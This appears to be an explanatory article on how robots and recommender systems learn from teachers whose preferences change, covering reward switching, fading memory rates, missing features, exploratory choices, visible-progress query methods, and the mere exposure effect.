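A learner can instead estimate separate reward functions for different periods. If nothing limits how often the reward can change, the learner could explain all ten answers perfectly by giving each its own reward function, but it could not predict the eleventh. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that even with a fixed reward, infinitely many reward functions may explain the same behaviour, and that a changing reward adds this ambiguity at every step. One of its remedies is to prefer explanations in which the reward function switches only a few times. This suits a teacher who changes her mind rarely and abruptly. If a teacher gradually comes to prefer the short path over several weeks, the learner may infer a sudden switch that never happened.

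A tracking algorithm doesn't need to find the switch. In its simplest form, it moves its estimate part of the way towards each new answer:

new estimate = old estimate + μ × (answer − old estimate)

If the step size μ shrinks as answers accumulate, the estimate settles and later changes barely affect it, whereas a constant μ keeps the estimate moving. A constant μ of 0.2 has much the same effect as a γ of 0.8. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses a constant step size in a more elaborate algorithm and analyses how well it tracks a reward function that jumps at times unknown to the learner. The agents in the analysis are simulated learners whose behaviour follows known equations, so it is weak evidence about a person who changes how she teaches.

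A third approach is to look for a visible cause of the change. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) assumes that people's preferences respond to the behaviour of other agents around the robot, and uses a hierarchy of comparison queries to learn how. A passenger might want her car to wait patiently behind a slow driver but to overtake one who has stopped for no reason. A learner that has modelled this pattern can go back to her earlier preference when traffic returns to normal, while a learner with fading memory might have lost it. But the model doesn't account for a passenger who changes her mind for private reasons.

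### Adding features the learner lacked

Sometimes a person's answers reverse even though their preferences haven't changed. Suppose the laptop was on the desk during the five rejections and somebody then took it away. A learner that records only the length of each path will infer with high confidence that the woman's preferences switched, so it will send the mug over the keyboard when the laptop comes back. If the learner also records the distance from the laptop, one constant reward function explains all ten answers.

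Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, tested how a robot learns when it lacks a feature that matters to its teacher. Five hundred simulated people, whose rewards depended on three features, each gave a robot arm one demonstration and answered ten preference queries. A learner that knew all three features did well. When the researchers removed one, the same learner got further from what the person wanted as it received more answers, because it attributed them all to the two remaining features.

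Mehta and Losey compare two ways to handle a feature missing from the robot's list. A method called FERL asks the teacher to demonstrate the missing feature separately before teaching the task. Their own method works without a list of features, training a neural network to score the person's demonstrations, corrections and chosen paths higher than the alternatives, which include slightly altered copies of the demonstrations. With one feature missing, the network beat FERL in all three simulated tasks. With all the features known, it did worse than FERL in two of them because it had to learn from scratch the features FERL already had. The network also did well when fifteen people taught a robot arm, but the researchers had assigned the tasks.

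FERL also requires the teacher to notice what is missing and find a way to show it. Tags like those in structured labelling could help her name it. Neither method shows whether she cared about the laptop before she mentioned it. If she began to care only on the sixth trip, a learner that applies the new feature to her earlier answers will interpret them wrongly.

### Learning from what people explore

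Most of these methods treat a choice as a statement of preference, but a person who is still looking around may choose something just to see what it does. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) presents CLEA, a method that uses such choices. Twenty-five people designed signals for a small wheeled robot that helped them find lost items. They browsed thousands of videos, sounds and head movements, up to a hundred at a time, and tried the interesting ones on the robot. On average, each participant tried about 73 options, at about 9 seconds per option, and answered about 15 preference queries, at 27 seconds per query.

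CLEA doesn't assume that they liked what they tried. It learns a set of features, which place every behaviour at a point in a space, by taking two behaviours that a person tried and one that she ignored, or the reverse. The training penalty is

max(distance between the matching pair − distance to the odd one out + margin, 0)

so the penalty disappears once the matching pair is closer together than the odd one out by at least the margin. If the pair are 2 units apart, the odd one out is 3 units away and the margin is 2, the penalty is 1. Over many people, behaviours that attract the same kind of curiosity end up near one another.

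The researchers then asked 42 new people to rank behaviours and checked how well different sets of features captured their preferences. A version of CLEA came closest to the person's favourite in 13 of 15 comparisons, but the winning scores averaged only between 0.18 and 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match. In a separate test that predicted people's choices among head movements, the best versions of CLEA did no better than a network with random, untrained features.

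Dennler and colleagues warn that CLEA may work less well once people know a robot and stop exploring. CLEA may also count an option as ignored when its thumbnail was unclear or the person was in a hurry. CLEA learns which differences between behaviours matter to people in general. A separate step then fits one fixed reward function to each new user's rankings, so a change of mind during ranking causes the same problem as before.

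### Options that visibly improve

Some learning algorithms ask questions that are efficient for the robot but discouraging for the teacher. An algorithm that picks queries for their information gain, meaning how much it expects to learn from the answer, favours options that score equally under its current estimate of what the teacher wants. As that estimate becomes more accurate, the options come to look equally mediocre to her, so she sees no improvement even though the robot is learning.

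CMA-ES is a search algorithm that draws candidates at random around its current best guess, then moves the guess towards the ones the person ranked highest. The options improve, but they often look too similar to rank. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CMA-ES-IG, which addresses this problem by drawing many candidates, sorting them into clusters and showing the person the centre of each cluster.

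In simulations, it showed better options on average than plain CMA-ES or the information-gain method, whatever the number of features. With 16 or 32 features, it also estimated the person's preferences more accurately than the information-gain method did, but with 4 or 8 it was less accurate. With four features, its estimates' alignment with the true preference averaged 0.88, against 0.93 for information gain.

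Fourteen people then used all three methods to teach one robot to hand them objects and another to express emotions. They preferred CMA-ES-IG and rated it the most adaptive, at 5.2 on a scale from 0 to 8, compared with 4.5 for information gain. These two robots used four and six features, a range in which information gain had been more accurate in the simulations. Participants may therefore have preferred CMA-ES-IG because they could see it making progress, even if it learned slightly less about them. The study did not test whether they were still happy with the final behaviour a week later.

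Visible progress could help an undecided teacher, since she can react only to what she sees. But CMA-ES-IG also assumes a fixed reward and searches mostly around what she has liked so far. If she changes her mind late in the session, few of the options on screen may resemble what she now wants. Participants in a pilot study asked for a way to refer back to earlier movements, and the researchers added a box for saving a favourite. The box lets her return to one earlier movement, but it doesn't help her find movements the search never reached.

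### How quickly to adapt

Every method that can forget needs a rate of forgetting. The table applies the fading weights to three teachers. The first rejects the short path five times and then accepts it five times. The second rejects it ten times and then presses the wrong key once. The third has rejected it 50 times and now wants it permanently.

| γ | Estimated acceptance rate after five rejections and five acceptances | Estimated acceptance rate after ten rejections and one slip | Acceptances needed to reach 50% after 50 rejections |
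|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no fading) | 50% | 9% | 50 |
| 0.95 | 56% | 12% | 13 |
| 0.8 | 75% | 22% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 97% | 50% | 1 |

A robot with γ at 0.5 follows the first teacher almost at once, but after a single slip it is uncertain about something the second teacher has told it ten times. A robot without fading is barely affected by the slip, but it keeps pursuing a goal the third teacher has abandoned, and the longer she has used it, the longer she has to correct it. No value of γ is right for all three teachers, because the first acceptance after a run of rejections looks the same whether it is a slip or a change of mind.

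Simulations with drifting preferences show similar problems. *PREFER* (2026) describes a system that writes personalised summaries of reviews and learns which aspects each reader cares about. When the researchers gradually moved a simulated reader's interest from one aspect to another, the system's estimates lagged behind. In a test of *PEARL*, three-quarters of the simulated users reversed their preferences over three rounds of training. *PEARL* overtook a greedy method only in the fourth round, once the preferences had stopped changing, and finished 3.6 points ahead. Trying out options while preferences were still changing improved later results, but a user whose preferences kept changing might have had the weaker early results without the later improvement.

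How fast a robot should adapt depends on how much harm an error could do. Fast adaptation does little harm when the robot is learning how wide a detour to take, because it can correct a mistake on the next trip. It is riskier when the robot is learning how close to the laptop it can carry an open mug, since a single spill could damage the laptop. A robot could also keep both a fast and a slow estimate and ask the teacher when the two differ widely. After the ten answers in the coffee example, the fast estimate (γ = 0.5) would be 97% and the slow one (γ = 1) 50%, so the robot would have good reason to ask her which path she wants from now on.

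### When the options shape the preference

All of these methods choose what the teacher sees next. A poor choice of options slows her down or leaves her stuck if she is discovering a preference. When she is constructing one, the options also help determine what she ends up wanting. In the assistive bandit, the robot steers its user's experience by trying places for her, which is helpful if the payoffs are fixed. If the payoffs can change, the same trials could make her like the places the robot happens to try.

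Suppose a teacher likes a path a little more each time she watches it, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. She starts out indifferent between a short path and a longer one, and the robot more often shows her the one she seems to prefer. If a few of her early answers happen to favour the short path, she sees it more and comes to like it more. After a month, the robot predicts her choices very well. But if those early answers had gone the other way, it could have predicted the opposite preference just as well, so its accuracy doesn't show that it found a preference she had at the start.

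*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) simulates how recommendations affect preferences under this and other psychological effects. One of these, hedonic adaptation, pulls preferences back towards a personal baseline. When it was the only effect, simulated users ended up at their baseline whatever the system recommended. When mere exposure was added, recommendations did change their preferences, but less than they would have without hedonic adaptation. The researchers built these effects into the simulated users, so the results show what each effect would do but not how strong it is in real people.

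Some randomness in the options may help. In *PREFER*, a version that chose partly at random what to include in a summary recovered better when the reader's interests changed than one that didn't. The paper attributes this to less locking in of early choices. But the teacher then has to sit through paths that the robot predicts she will dislike.

They would also let a company with robots in many offices test whether the path a teacher sees first affects their later preferences. The company would randomly choose which path each new teacher sees first, then compare the teachers' preferences after months of use.
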